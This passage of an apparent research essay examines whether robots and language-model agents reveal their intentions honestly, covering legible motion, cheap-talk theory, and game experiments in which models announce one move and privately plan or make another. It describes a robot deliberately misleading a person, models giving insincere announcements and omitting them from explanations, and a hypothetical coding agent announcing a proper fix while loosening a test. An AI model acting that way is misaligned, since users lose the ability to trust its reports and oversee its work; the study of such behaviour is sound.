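A revealing plan can fail if the observer misunderstands what the agent can do. Suppose the observer believes that the back passage is a dead end. When the robot enters it, the shortest delivery to either office now seems to take eight steps, so the probability of B stays at 0.50 despite the robot's extra step.

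Persiani and Hellström therefore calculate legibility in the observer's version of the task, which the planner has to estimate. In their example, a scout robot searches a dangerous building for people while a commander follows it on a map that shows no obstacles. The robot crosses some obstacles to take a route that looks distinctive on the commander's map. It has already told the commander its goal by speech, and the route continues to confirm it. Their experiments tested only observers with missing information, not observers with false beliefs.

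*Balancing Explicability and Explanations in Human-Aware Planning* points out that the same mismatch can make efficient behaviour look wrong. The agent can then do something closer to what the person expects, or explain what the person has misunderstood. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024), in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, treat these as the two basic options. The mail robot would need only one sentence, saying that the passage leads to office B, to correct the observer's picture for all later deliveries. An explanation like this can make actions more revealing even though it announces no intention.

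People may also suspect that the agent has a goal they haven't considered. In *A Bayesian Account of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction*, Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues (2020) represent this suspicion by including among the observer's hypotheses one in which the robot acts at random. A plan is explicable to the extent that the observer favours hypotheses other than the random one, and legible to the extent that they favour those with the true goal, so a plan that makes no sense to the observer cannot be legible.

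They tested this with an office robot that might be fetching coffee or mail, or doing something else. Some participants saw it make a detour after which it could no longer reach the mail. Under earlier theories of legibility, this would be strong evidence that it was fetching coffee, but 27 of the 30 participants who saw the detour said it was fetching neither. Of the 31 who saw it take the expected path to the coffee, 28 identified the goal. The researchers had encouraged doubt by mentioning other possible tasks and adding a plant and a bin to the picture, but real offices contain such things too. The detour was also drastic, so a single extra step might not arouse the same suspicion.

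Miura and Zilberstein's observer-aware planning framework handles these properties together by rewarding an agent according to what the observer believes. *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability* (Lepers, Thomas and Buffet, 2025) extends it to observers who see only part of the work and to goals that change along the way. For legibility, the agent loses reward as the observer's belief moves away from certainty about the current goal. For explicability, it loses reward as random behaviour becomes a more likely explanation of its actions. For predictability, it loses reward as a sensible guess about its next action becomes more likely to be wrong. The planner still needs a model of how the observer reasons and a description of what each action does. Tool calls rarely come with such a description, so a language model might have to estimate the observer's beliefs instead.

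## Speech compared with motion in robot experiments

Roboticists have tested the Comprehension premise by comparing how well people understand a robot's words and its movements.

Cohen and colleagues made the most direct comparison, using videos of a four-legged robot called Spot. Each of the 210 participants watched ten of 78 clips. The clips lasted about ten seconds and covered four situations: meeting a pedestrian at a crossing, turning, passing someone and starting to move. Within each situation, the robot's path stayed the same and only the signal changed. The robot signaled by leaning to one side, crouching to give way, showing lights, displaying a phrase such as "TURNING LEFT", or speaking the same phrase. Participants then predicted its next action from six options.

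With no signal, they were right about 14% of the time, close to the 17% expected from guessing. Body movement raised this to about 44%, lights to 58%, speech to 82% and text to 88%. Adding a second signal that agreed with the lights, speech or text did not improve accuracy further.

Participants' confidence did not follow their accuracy. On a seven-point scale, it averaged 4.7 with no signal and 4.2 with body movement, even though movement tripled the share of correct answers. With speech or text, it was above 5.5. People may learn something from a movement without feeling sure enough to act on it, like the participants in the tea study who guessed the right cup and then looked back to check.

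The size of the gap is partly due to the set-up. Someone who had just read "TURNING LEFT" only had to find "Turn Left" in the list of answers. The researchers also enlarged the display in the videos, and they acknowledge that online clips may make explicit signals seem more effective than they would be in person. They based the movements on animation principles and earlier studies of posture, and did not optimize them for legibility. Optimized motion can do much better when there are few possible goals, as Liu, Li and colleagues found in their two-target simulation. Except in one set of deliberately conflicting clips, everything Spot said or displayed was true.

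### People who are busy with something else

In *A Service Robot’s Guide to Interacting with “Busy” Customers*, Nukala, Sushma and colleagues (2025) compared speech and movement in an in-person experiment with 24 people who were playing a typing game on their phones. A service robot brought two cups and made a sound to get the player's attention. It then indicated the right cup by speech, by a picture on its screen, by movement (a small bow, then a turn that brought the right cup closer), or by all three.

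Participants took the correct cup 46% of the time with movement alone, no better than chance, and 96% of the time with all three signals. Speech alone was also significantly more accurate than movement alone. Participants often missed the movements or did not realize that the nearer cup was theirs. The movements were a bow and a turn, which represent little of what motion can convey, so the result is mainly evidence against subtle gestures.

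The researchers concluded that the screen conveyed the robot's intention best and that speech was better for getting attention. The first conclusion conflicts with the participants' ratings, in which speech scored 4.12 out of 5 for making the robot's goals clear and the screen scored 3.67. The screen did have a practical advantage, because players could glance at it when it suited them, whereas they had to remember a spoken instruction until they were ready to act.

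### When a signal is worth sending

Too many explicit signals can also distract or annoy people, so *Efficient and Trustworthy Social Navigation Via Explicit and Implicit Robot-Human Communication* (Che, Okamura and Sadigh, 2018) penalizes each one in its planner for a robot that has to cross a person's path. The planner predicts how the person will respond to each combination of movement and signal. It then maximizes a weighted sum of the robot's progress, the person's ease, and safety, minus a fixed penalty for each explicit signal. In simulation, the robot signalled only when it started from a range of positions that left it unclear who should go first. When it started much nearer or much farther away, its position already made the order clear, so a signal was not worth the penalty.

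The planner assumes that people combine the two channels by Bayes' rule:

P(intent | motion, signal) ∝ P(motion | intent) × P(signal | intent) × P(intent)

The motion term rests on the same assumption of efficiency as the model of legible motion. The signal term starts strong and fades, because a robot's short-term intentions may change. With two possible intents, a signal multiplies the odds of the one it announces by A × exp(−t/M) + 1, where t is the time since the signal, A sets its initial strength and M sets how slowly it fades. If A is 18, a person who had thought the two intents equally likely would be 95% sure of the announced one at first, 88% sure after time M and 65% sure after 3M.

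Twelve people then tried to cross the path of a real robot, which gave way in some trials and went first in others. The explicit signal was a vibration from a wearable device. Participants had learned beforehand that three short pulses meant "you go first" and one long pulse meant "the robot goes first". Someone who understood the robot's intent would pass in front of it when it gave way and behind it when it did not.

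| Robot's behaviour | Passed in front when the robot gave way | Passed in front when the robot went first | Trust (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance only | 33% | 55% | 3.3 |
| Planned motion | 72% | 50% | 4.6 |
| Planned motion and signals | 94% | 11% | 6.6 |

Planned motion helped people recognize that the robot was giving way, but not that it was going first. People can see a robot slow down, but one that keeps going may not have reacted to them yet. The motion also depended on what the person did. Timid participants hung back, so the robot sometimes had no reason to slow down, and they never saw the movement that would have signaled them to go ahead. The study shows how much a clear signal adds to motion, although the signal was a learned code rather than speech, and the planner did not directly optimize legibility.

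### A true claim that people doubted

People can understand a sentence and still not act on it. In *Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Nikolaidis, Kwon and colleagues (2017) had 151 people work online with the robot HERB to carry a table out of a room. The pair could rotate the table either way, but the robot's sensors could detect the exit only if the robot ended up facing the door. The researchers made the worse direction look shorter. If a participant chose it, the robot tried to turn the table the other way, and the table didn't move.

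The robot's planner estimated how likely each person was to change direction after such a disagreement, and used this to decide whether to insist, speak or give in. With motion alone, 60% of participants switched to the better direction. When the robot could also say "Let's rotate the table clockwise", all of them did, and they found it about as trustworthy as the silent robot. When it could instead say "I think I know the best way of doing the task", 79% switched, not significantly more than with motion alone. Some participants in both speaking groups switched after a single disagreement and never heard the robot speak, so these figures reflect the whole strategy, not just the sentence.

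The robot's claim was true, but participants could not check it. One said the robot "thinks that he knows better than me". In a follow-up, the researchers dropped "I think" to make the sentence more assertive. 90% switched, again not a significant improvement, and several participants still did not believe the robot. Nikolaidis and colleagues suggest that people may also have found the claim unhelpful or even offensive because it came without a reason. They contrast it with an earlier driving study in which the car explained that there was an obstacle ahead, and the driver could see it.

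This experiment measured whether people followed the robot, which is only indirect evidence of whether they understood it. The 40% who resisted the silent robot may still have understood which way it was turning. Of the two sentences, only the command named an action, so even someone who believed the claim would have had to work out the direction from the robot's movement. Similarly, a coding agent that announces "I'll take the best approach" doesn't tell its user what it will do.

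More specific speech does seem to help. In *CoRI*, Wang, Küçüktabak and colleagues (2025) used language models to turn a robot's planned path and camera image into sentences about what it would do next, for tasks such as feeding a person or washing their arm. Sixteen participants felt they understood the coming movement better with these sentences than with silence or a stock phrase naming the body part the robot was moving towards. The study relied on participants' own ratings and did not compare the sentences with legible motion.

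### Conflicting signals

In some of the Spot clips, two signals indicated different actions, such as a display reading "TURNING RIGHT" while the robot turned its body to the left. Cohen and colleagues had expected such conflicts to reduce confidence and trust. Confidence fell, but not below its level with no signal. It fell more sharply when body movement contradicted an explicit signal than when two explicit signals disagreed. Trust fell slightly, and no difference in trust between conditions was statistically significant. The ratings do not show which signal people believed.

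In the model used by Che and colleagues, whether a person believes a robot's signal or its motion depends on how much time has passed since the signal. Suppose a robot signals that it will go first but then slows down, and its motion favours giving way by five to one. With A at 18, the person would at first think it 79% likely that the robot would go first, but after time 2M this would fall to 41%. When the researchers simulated a false signal, belief likewise moved towards the signal and then back as the robot slowed. The model predicted this change, and the researchers did not measure anyone's beliefs.

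Kaleefathullah, Merat and colleagues (2020), in *External Human–Machine Interfaces Can Be Misleading*, studied how people respond to a false signal. Sixty people stood at the edge of a road in a walk-in simulator while a self-driving car approached. A band of light around the car meant that it was giving way, and the light was accurate for the first 36 trials. On the 37th, the light came on but the car kept going at 30 miles an hour. The researchers excluded seven people who had repeatedly walked in front of cars that were not stopping. Nineteen of the other 53 were on the road when the car passed. Almost everyone had first stopped at the kerb, and those who stepped out did so after the light came on.

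Trust fell to around 2 on a ten-point scale. When the light failed again 13 trials later, only five people were on the road, all from the group whose light normally came on a second after the car started braking. The other group's light normally came on a second before braking, and the researchers speculate that the first failure taught that group to wait and check that the car was slowing.

The signal was a light rather than speech, but the researchers had told participants exactly what it meant. The pedestrians' much stronger reaction suggests that the Spot clips understate the effect of conflicting signals, because viewers lost nothing by misjudging a clip, while the pedestrians discovered their error as the car reached them.

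The wording of a false signal may also matter. *Are eHMIs always helpful?* (2026), on external displays for self-driving cars, distinguishes messages that tell pedestrians what to do ("Walk") from messages that describe the car ("Braking"), and warns that overly prescriptive messages may prompt people to cross too early. A false command could therefore do more harm than a false description, even though the direct command worked so well in the table-carrying task.

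### Motion that misleads

Losey and Sadigh (2019), in *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust*, show how a robot can exploit someone who ignores what it says and watches what it does, even though this approach might seem safer.

Suppose a person and a robot are setting a table in two rounds. In each round, only one of them can bring plates, up to a maximum of two. Each scores one point for every plate on the table at the end, minus a penalty for carrying. For bringing u plates in a round, the robot loses 0.2 × u² points and the person loses 0.25 × u². The person does not know the robot's penalty.

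If the person did know it, they would leave the work to the robot, which would bring two plates in each round. The robot would score 4 − 0.2 × (4 + 4) = 2.4 and the person would score 4. The robot does better if it brings one plate and then stops, because the person infers that carrying plates is hard for the robot and brings two in the second round. The table ends up with three plates instead of four, so the robot scores 3 − 0.2 = 2.8 and the person scores 3 − 0.25 × 4 = 2.

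This works because the person is "trusting", meaning they assume that the robot acts as it would if they already knew its objective, and so never chooses an action to influence their beliefs. The observer in the model of legible motion makes a similar assumption. A person who allowed for the robot's incentives would still be fooled if they had little idea of its cost. If they were already fairly confident that the cost was low, a single plate would not change their mind, and the robot would do best to bring all four.

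Losey and Sadigh had ten people use a keyboard to help a virtual robot balance a pendulum on a cart. The robot's objective was to keep the pendulum upright while getting the person to do more of the work, which could be useful in rehabilitation. In half the trials, the robot began by pushing the pendulum off balance. Participants then did more of the balancing and were less likely to think the robot's goal was to keep the pendulum upright (3.45 against 5.60 on a seven-point scale). They still felt they understood its objective about as well as in the other trials (5.05 against 5.45, a difference that was not statistically significant). They were partly right, since the robot's objective did differ from theirs, but the pushes had hidden their shared goal of keeping the pendulum upright.

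A false statement or a misleading movement deceives people only if they draw the intended conclusion from it, so neither counts against the Comprehension premise. Direct comparisons support the premise, because people predict a robot's next action better from a true, specific statement than from its movements, at least when nobody has optimized those movements for legibility. The Sincerity premise covers whether a language-model agent's statements are true.

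## What an announcement of intent commits an agent to

An announcement of intent can fail even if it is true. Suppose an agent is tidying a user's project and writes "I will move the files to the archive folder." The user could read this as a prediction, a promise or a request for approval, and each reading sets a different standard for what the agent does next.

### Prediction, promise and request

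If the sentence is read as a prediction, it is false if the files stay where they are. A false prediction alone doesn't wrong anyone, since the agent may have had good grounds for it and then met an obstacle. The user has grounds for complaint if the agent was already disposed to do something else when it wrote the sentence. The Sincerity premise only requires reading the sentence as a prediction, because the premise concerns only whether the agent states what it is disposed to do.

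As a promise, the sentence entitles the user to have the agent move the files. If the agent leaves them in place without the user's agreement, it breaks the promise and wrongs the user. If the user writes "never mind" and the agent leaves the files alone, the prediction is false but the agent has broken no promise. The promise would be void if the files belonged to someone else and the agent had no right to move them. It is debatable whether a program can owe anyone anything. If it cannot, the obligation may fall on the company that offers the agent.

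If an agent's announcement that it will move files is a request, it is neither true nor false, and it doesn't permit the agent to act until the user says yes. That permission is invalid if the user agreed because of a wrong description of the files. If the agent moves the files after the user refuses, it wrongs the user by acting without permission, even though the announcement was accurate as a prediction.

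The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) distinguishes a statement of intention from a record of fact by where the mistake lies when words and actions don't match. A man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the list says butter and the man buys margarine, the mistake is in what he did, and he cannot fix it by changing the list. If the detective writes down butter when the man bought margarine, the mistake is in the notes. An agent's declared plan works like the shopping list, and its self-report should work like the detective's notes. If the agent departs from its plan, rewriting the plan afterwards does not correct the mistake, which is in what the agent did.

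An intention is still weaker than a promise. Michael Bratman, in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), described intentions as parts of larger plans, which people leave incomplete and fill in as they go. A plan is useful because it settles a question, so the planner and other people can arrange things around it. A reasonable planner therefore doesn't constantly reconsider a plan, but will revise it for a good reason. On this view, an agent that drops the move because it has learned something important has made no mistake. The Persistence premise fits Bratman's account but adds a duty closer to promising. The agent must tell the user about the change, because the user may be relying on the plan.

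### Three hard cases

*The agent learns something new halfway.* After moving half the files, it discovers that a nightly backup program reads them from their old folder. Its prediction now looks doubtful, and it has a good reason to revise its plan. A promise would still bind the agent, but the user would probably release it, since the move was for the user's benefit. An approval would carry less weight, because the user gave it without knowing about the backup. Whichever of these the announcement was, the agent should tell the user. If it had promised or asked, it should also wait for an answer before deciding what to do with the other files.

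If the user never replies to an announcement, that makes no difference to a prediction. If they never read a promise, they have not relied on it, so little is lost if the agent drops it. But an unanswered request gives no permission unless both sides agreed beforehand that silence would count as consent. An agent that announces a step and takes it in the same turn leaves no time for a reply, so it has not really made a request, even if it worded the announcement as one. An approval screen does make a request, because the software waits for the user's answer.

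*The agent took the step, but it had another effect.* The files are in the archive folder, but one of them overwrote an older file with the same name. The agent's prediction was true and it kept its promise. Anscombe pointed out that a single action has many descriptions and can be intentional under some of them and not others. Here, one command both moved the new file and destroyed the old one. The user approved the command only as a way to move the file, so the approval does not cover the loss. In terms of the argument that words are enough, Sincerity and Persistence held but Coverage failed. A promise to archive the files *safely* would have been broken, since it commits the agent to a result as well as a step.

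Agents could avoid much of this ambiguity by saying "I expect to move the files", "I'll move the files and tell you if I can't", or "May I move the files?"

### When cheap talk is informative

A user still needs a reason to believe the announcement. Economists have studied this problem as cheap talk, which Farrell and Rabin's *Cheap Talk* (1996) describes as costless, nonbinding and nonverifiable messages that may affect what the listener believes. They argue that such talk can still be useful, because the listener's response affects both sides and a speaker who would suffer from the listener's mistake has no reason to cause it.

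In one of their examples, Sally knows whether her ability is high or low, and an employer must decide whether to give her a demanding job or an easier one. If she is better off in the job that suits her ability, she will tell the truth and the employer can believe her. If the demanding job pays so well that she wants it regardless, she will claim high ability whether or not she has it, so the employer learns nothing from the claim. If she wants to seem only slightly abler than she is, a rough description of her ability can be credible even though a precise one would not be. The further her interests diverge from the employer's, the vaguer her claims must be to remain credible.

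A speaker can still change course after stating an intention, so Farrell and Rabin apply two tests to such statements. A statement is *self-signalling* if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. It is *self-committing* if, once the listener believes it, the speaker has reason to do what they said.

Suppose Susan and Roberto want to have dinner together. Each gets 3 points if they go to the same good restaurant and nothing if they go to different ones. When Susan says which restaurant she is going to, her statement passes both tests. Now suppose they are working on a joint project, and each gets 7 points if both work hard and 6 if neither does. If only one works hard, that person gets 5 and the other gets 8. Susan's statement that she will work hard fails both tests, because she wants Roberto to believe it whatever she plans to do, and she does better by slacking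 even if he believes her.

The stag hunt is harder to judge. Artemis and Calliope must each choose to hunt stag or rabbits. They get 9 points each if both hunt stag and 7 each if both hunt rabbits. If they choose differently, the stag hunter gets 0 and the rabbit hunter gets 8. Artemis announces that she will hunt stag. The announcement is self-committing, because if Calliope believes it and hunts stag, Artemis gets 9 by joining her and 8 by hunting rabbits. But it is not self-signalling, because even if Artemis plans to hunt rabbits, she prefers Calliope to hunt stag, which gives Artemis 8 points instead of 7.

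The game theorist Robert Aumann argued in 1990 that such an announcement therefore conveys no information. Farrell and Rabin acknowledged the strength of this argument but suspected that talk would help anyway. Talk would have to make Calliope very confident that Artemis will hunt stag. If she thinks Artemis will do so with probability p, she expects 9p points from stag and 8p + 7(1 − p) from rabbits, so stag is the better choice only if p is greater than 7/8.

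Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, tested Aumann's argument on students in Barcelona, using written messages and three versions of the stag hunt, one with these payoffs multiplied by ten. When one player announced a move and then chose, 95% of announcements were for stag, the cooperative move, and 94% of those were true. Without messages, players chose stag only 35% of the time. In a prisoner's dilemma, which has the same structure as Susan and Roberto's project, 79% of senders announced cooperation, but only about 10% of them followed through. The students were evidently willing to write something false when they could gain from it.

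The order of events mattered too. When senders had to fix their choice before writing the message, only 57% of their announcements of the cooperative move were true. Nearly everyone cooperated in two of the six groups, while almost everyone in two others soon stopped. People seem to treat announcing an intention they have yet to act on differently from describing a choice they have already made, even though the payoffs are the same.

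Other experiments supported Aumann. Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, found that agreements were fragile when players strictly preferred that their opponent make one particular move. Both players sent messages in their experiment. When Charness reran it with only one sender, players made the cooperative move 90% of the time, compared with 42% in the original. He could not be certain which difference between the experiments was responsible.

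### Language models in one-shot games

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, gave nine language models similar choices in six games for groups of three to five players. Each prompt contained the rules, an instruction to maximize the model's own payout, and the public announcements of the model and the other players. The model then chose its move in private. On average, models departed from their announcements in 56.6% of scenarios, with rates ranging from 29% for the small Qwen3-30B to 68% for Gemini 3 Flash.

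But the models had not written these announcements. The researchers assigned every possible combination so that each model would face the same opportunities. This makes the headline figure hard to read as a rate of broken promises. In the Diner's Dilemma, for example, players split a restaurant bill equally. The expensive dish gives 10 points of enjoyment and costs 8, and the cheap one gives 5 and costs 2. With five diners, switching to the expensive dish adds 5 points of enjoyment and only 1.2 to the diner's own share of the bill, so the switch always leaves that diner better off. An agent that always ordered the expensive dish would contradict its assigned announcement half the time, because half the announcements were for the cheap dish. In the Public Goods game, where players contribute between 0 and 5 tokens to a shared pool, an agent that always gave nothing would depart from its announcement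 in five scenarios out of six, or 83%. GPT-5 departed from its announcement in 50% of scenarios in the first game and about 83% in the second, as it would have if it had ignored the announcements.

Some departures were also sensible revisions. In one scenario, three fishers share a lake that collapses if they catch more than nine fish in total. The model has announced that it will take two fish, and the others have announced four each. If everyone does as announced, the catch is ten and nobody earns anything. The model can save the lake and earn a point by taking one fish instead. Shi and colleagues count this as a lie, but one that benefits the agent without harming the group. Models made departures of this kind in 72.9% of the scenarios that allowed them. They also departed from their announcements in 38.4% of the scenarios where doing so could benefit the agent only at the group's expense.

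The researchers also had another model, GPT-5.1, read the explanations that accompanied 20,428 departures. About half did not mention the announcement at all. Another 30% acknowledged the change in neutral terms, such as adjusting or reconsidering. Only 16% described it as something like a lie or a broken promise, or reasoned strategically about it. GPT-5-mini left the announcement out of 83% of its explanations, while Qwen3-235B left it out of 19%. The prompt asked only for brief reasoning, so a model could have taken the announcement into account without mentioning it. Still, a user who searched such explanations for admissions of dishonesty would miss most of the departures. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave one of the more explicit explanations, writing that "there's no enforcement mechanism for announcements in the rules". The lack of enforcement is a reason to deny that the announcement was a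 promise, but the announcement was still a false prediction.

### Repeated games with a private plan

In a companion study, *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let the models write their own announcements. They put five agents in a group and had them play the same six games for ten rounds. Each agent went through four steps per round.

1. It wrote a private plan, stating what it would do and what it would say.
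2. It announced a move publicly, after seeing the announcements of any agents before it.
3. It saw all the announcements and chose its actual move in private.
4. It learned what everyone had done and rated how far it trusted each of the others.

Comparing the agent's private plan with its announcement separates two kinds of departure. If the plan already named a different move, the announcement was insincere. If the plan matched the announcement but the agent then did something else, the announcement was sincere but the agent did not keep to it.

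Writing their own announcements did not make the models keep to them. In groups where all five agents used the same model, agents departed from their announcements about 49% of the time on average. In about four in five of those departures, the announcement had already contradicted the agent's plan. In the Diner's Dilemma, GPT-5.2 departed in 96.7% of cases and had almost always planned to.

The averages combine games with very different departure rates. Claude Opus 4.6 never departed from its announcement in the Weakest Link game, where the group's reward depends on the member who puts in the least effort, but it departed in 62% of cases in the Volunteer's Dilemma, where one player has to give up some reward to benefit the rest. Llama 4 Maverick's rate ranged from 10% to 98.6%. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, GPT-5.2 had planned fewer than one in twenty of its departures. The best move in that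 game depends on whether someone else volunteers, so the others' announcements gave the agent a reason to reconsider. If an agent changes its mind in this way without saying so, the change counts against Persistence but not against Sincerity.

The prompts may have encouraged insincerity. They required the intended move and the public statement as separate items, and emphasized that the final choice was private. A model that announces a different move from the one it intends under this format might not do so unprompted. Planning a move before announcing one may also have mattered. In the stag hunt, Charness found announcements less reliable when senders had already fixed their choice, although the agents here could still change theirs.

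Some agents made false announcements without trying to gain anything. Llama agents playing the Diner's Dilemma together usually announced the expensive dish and then ordered the cheap one. They contradicted themselves in 98.4% of cases yet earned 2.99 points each per round, almost the 3 points that full cooperation gives. GPT-5.2 agents ordered the expensive dish and earned 2 points each per round.

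The models also differed in how they treated announcements. When one Llama agent played with four Claude agents and announced first, it earned 0.02 points per round and they earned 2.62. With four GPT-5.2 agents, it earned 0.82 and they earned 2.37. Shi and colleagues suggest that Llama took the others' announcements as commitments and cooperated in response, while the other two models treated them as nonbinding. Llama's losses were larger when it announced last and had more announcements to go on. This explanation does not fit every result, though, since two Llama agents playing with three GPT-5.2 agents earned 2.85 points more than the GPT-5.2 agents did.

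In groups that mixed only Claude and GPT-5.2, about nine in ten agents announced the cheap dish in the first round and ordered the expensive one. By the fourth round, all of them announced the expensive dish and ordered it, and their average trust in each other had risen from about 1.3 to 4 out of 5. They earned 2 points throughout. Their announcements had become accurate, but still didn't commit them to do anything for anyone else.

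Newer models can still say one thing and do another. In *From Apology to Action*, Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026) told pairs of agents how a previous round of the prisoner's dilemma had gone, let them apologize, and then had them choose again. An apology usually implies that the speaker will behave better, though it is not an announcement of intent. Mistral Large 3 apologized after being exploited and went on defecting even when its opponent cooperated. In a second experiment, agents could back an apology by taking on some of the other's penalty, but this did not reliably make the apology a guide to their later behavior. After one agent had defected against a cooperator, apologies with compensation led to mutual cooperation between GPT-5.5 agents and between Gemini 3.1 Pro agents, but not between agents running Claude Opus 4.8 or Mistral.

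### Steadier play without truer words

One result seems to suggest the opposite. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) had agents based on four small open models play four two-player games for ten rounds. In half the games, each agent sent a one-sentence message before every move. Agents changed their move from one round to the next 63.8% of the time without messages and 18.9% of the time with them.

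The first of these figures is surprisingly high, because an agent that chose at random each round, with fixed probabilities, would switch at most half the time. Two of the models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Granite 3.3 8B, alternated between the two moves in most games, and messages largely stopped this. Switching fell by 83 and 74 percentage points in these two models, but by only 15 and 8 points in the others. Part of the effect may not depend on what the messages said. When the researchers replayed Qwen's decisions with unrelated text in place of the other agent's message, expected switching fell by 7 points, compared with 13 points with the real message.

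The study did not check whether agents did what they announced. A diner who announces the cheap dish but orders the expensive one in all ten rounds never switches but breaks every announcement. GPT-5.2 behaved almost exactly this way. The three studies therefore do not conflict.

| | Shi and colleagues, one-shot games | Shi and colleagues, repeated games | Lorè and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the announcement | The researchers | The agent, after a private plan | The agent |
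| Rounds | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| What the study counted | Moves that differed from the announcement | Moves that differed from the announcement, and whether the plan already did | Moves that differed from the agent's previous move |
| Result | 56.6% | 0% to 98.6%, depending on model and game | 63.8% without messages, 18.9% with them |

Steady behaviour has some value to users even if an agent's announcements are worthless, because they can predict what the agent will do from its record. But this helps only with tasks that resemble earlier ones.

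### From games to an agent that serves a user

The agents in the games with announcements had instructions to maximize their own payoff, whereas a coding agent is supposed to pursue its user's goals. If it does, its announcements are like Susan's choice of restaurant, and it gains nothing by making a false one. So the percentages from these games don't estimate how often coding agents mislead their users. They do show that announcing a move often doesn't keep these models from making a different one with a higher payoff.

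Interests can diverge in a coding task too. Suppose training has rewarded a model for getting its work accepted, and users tend to stop an agent that proposes to loosen a test. An agent disposed to do whatever gets the work accepted would announce a proper repair whether or not it was about to loosen the test. It would be in the same position as Sally when she wants the better job regardless of her ability, and the user would learn nothing from its announcement. The theory thus suggests that a user should be most sceptical when the agent would need the same approval, or benefit from the same belief, whatever it was going to do.

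A user also has an action log, so an agent's announcements are easier to verify than cheap talk in the strict sense. In the repeated games, where all agents saw what the others had done after each round, this kind of checking seemed to help only sometimes. In the Public Goods game, GPT-5.2's departures from its announcements fell from 97% in the first round to 5% in the last, while Llama's stayed between 83% and 91%. GPT-5.2's payoffs ended close to what players earn when nobody contributes, so it had apparently learned to announce its selfish moves honestly. That would be an improvement for a user who can reject a planned action, but the players could not veto each other's moves. The games therefore test announcements as predictions and promises, but not as requests for approval. They also can't measure how often an agent contradicts itself when it has nothing to gain, which requires tasks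 where no other move has a higher payoff than the announced one.

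## Whether agents carry out the decision they have just stated

Say-do consistency is easiest to measure for a single decision. The agent states what it will do and acts at once, and a researcher checks whether the action matches the statement. In the games with public announcements, agents could gain by misleading each other. But in Wang's poker games, an agent had nothing to gain by stating one move and making another, because the other players' prompts described only the state of the game and not the agent's stated move.

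Several other properties are easy to confuse with this one, and an agent can have any of them without the rest.

| Property | What it concerns | Example of failure at the poker table |
|---|---|---|
| Say-do consistency | Whether the action matches the stated decision | The agent writes "fold" and raises |
| Valid reasoning | Whether the stated decision follows from the reasoning above it | The reasoning implies a raise, but the agent writes "call" and calls |
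| Faithful reasoning | Whether the reasoning text influenced the decision | The agent makes the same decision when researchers replace its reasoning |
| Agreement between professed and revealed preferences | Whether choices in particular cases fit the values the agent professes | The agent says it favours bold play but usually folds |
| Competence | Whether the action is a good one | The agent writes "fold" and folds the best hand |

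### The stated decision and the move

Wang had three models play 200 hands each of Texas Hold'em. In each game, the four players were copies of the same model with different instructions. One copy had to reason step by step and write a line such as "DECISION: call" before making its move. In further runs with two of the models, all four players wrote a decision line.

Wang measured contradictions in two ways. One program read the decision line, and the other searched the reasoning for phrases such as "should raise" or "best to call" and took the last one it found.

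| Model | Contradictions, from the decision line | Responses with a readable line | Contradictions, from free text | Responses with a readable phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 95% | 26.4% | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 1.8% | 100% | 22.0% | 76% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 1.4% | 62% | Too few to measure | Under 1% |

The second program did badly because people and models mention options they don't choose. If an agent writes "It's best to call. With a stronger hand I should raise" and then calls, the program records the stated decision as a raise and counts a contradiction. Judging by the confidence intervals, Haiku's two figures come from different runs, so Flash-Lite gives the cleaner comparison.

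A measured rate of contradiction includes errors in interpreting the agents' statements. If agents contradict themselves 1% of the time and a program misreads 5% of their statements, most of the contradictions it reports will be its own errors. Coding agents usually announce their next step in ordinary prose, so this problem affects any attempt to compare their announcements with their action logs. Wang recommends asking agents for an explicit conclusion that a program can check. But writing that conclusion might itself make an agent more consistent, and the results would then overstate the consistency of agents that don't write one.

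The poker test was also about as easy as a test of say-do consistency can be, because the decision line and the move were next to each other in the same output and the agent chose from at most four kinds of move. Even a low rate of contradiction can matter over a long task. If an agent announced each of forty tool calls and had an independent 1% chance of contradicting each announcement, the chance of at least one contradiction would be 33%.

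### A 42% chance and a cautious call

The poker agents had more trouble turning their reasoning into a decision. To study this step, Wang had them write down two numbers and a rule before deciding. The first number was equity, the agent's estimate of its chance of winning the hand. The second was the pot odds, the cost of calling divided by the size of the pot after the call. If the pot holds 50 chips and a call costs 10, the pot odds are 10/60, or 0.167. An agent gains on average by calling when its equity is higher than the pot odds.

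The rule was to fold if equity was below the pot odds, raise if it was more than 0.05 above them, and call otherwise. In one case Haiku gave its equity as 0.42 and the pot odds as 0.167, and copied out the rule correctly. Its equity was 0.253 above the pot odds, so the rule required a raise. Haiku wrote "call", explaining that "Raising is not justified given the hand's marginal strength against multiple opponents", and then called.

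Haiku made the call it had just stated, so its say-do consistency was perfect here, but the decision did not follow from its own figures. The call may not have been bad poker, since the rule is only a rough guide, but Haiku had been told to apply it. An observer could have predicted the call from the decision line alone, but working through the reasoning would have led them to expect a raise.

In 62% of cases, Haiku's decision matched the one the rule gives when applied to a computed estimate of equity. Of the 653 mismatches Wang could trace, about 38% came from a poor estimate of equity and 29% were close calls. In the other 33% (218 cases), Haiku misapplied the rule to reasonable figures, and all but one of these errors were too cautious. A model that was simply bad at comparing numbers should have erred in both directions.

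Telling Haiku to apply the rule mechanically, without reconsidering the hand, cut these errors from 13.9% to 6.8% of decisions. DeepSeek-Reasoner rarely made them, and its mistakes came mostly from poor estimates of equity. The models therefore differed in how prone they were to these errors, but all three carried out nearly every decision they stated.

### When a decision forms

An agent might do what it says because it had already chosen the action, or because saying so made it more likely to act that way. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how decisions form in gpt-oss-20b, a fairly small open model from OpenAI. The model received a text map of a nine-by-nine grid and had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal, moving one cell at a time.

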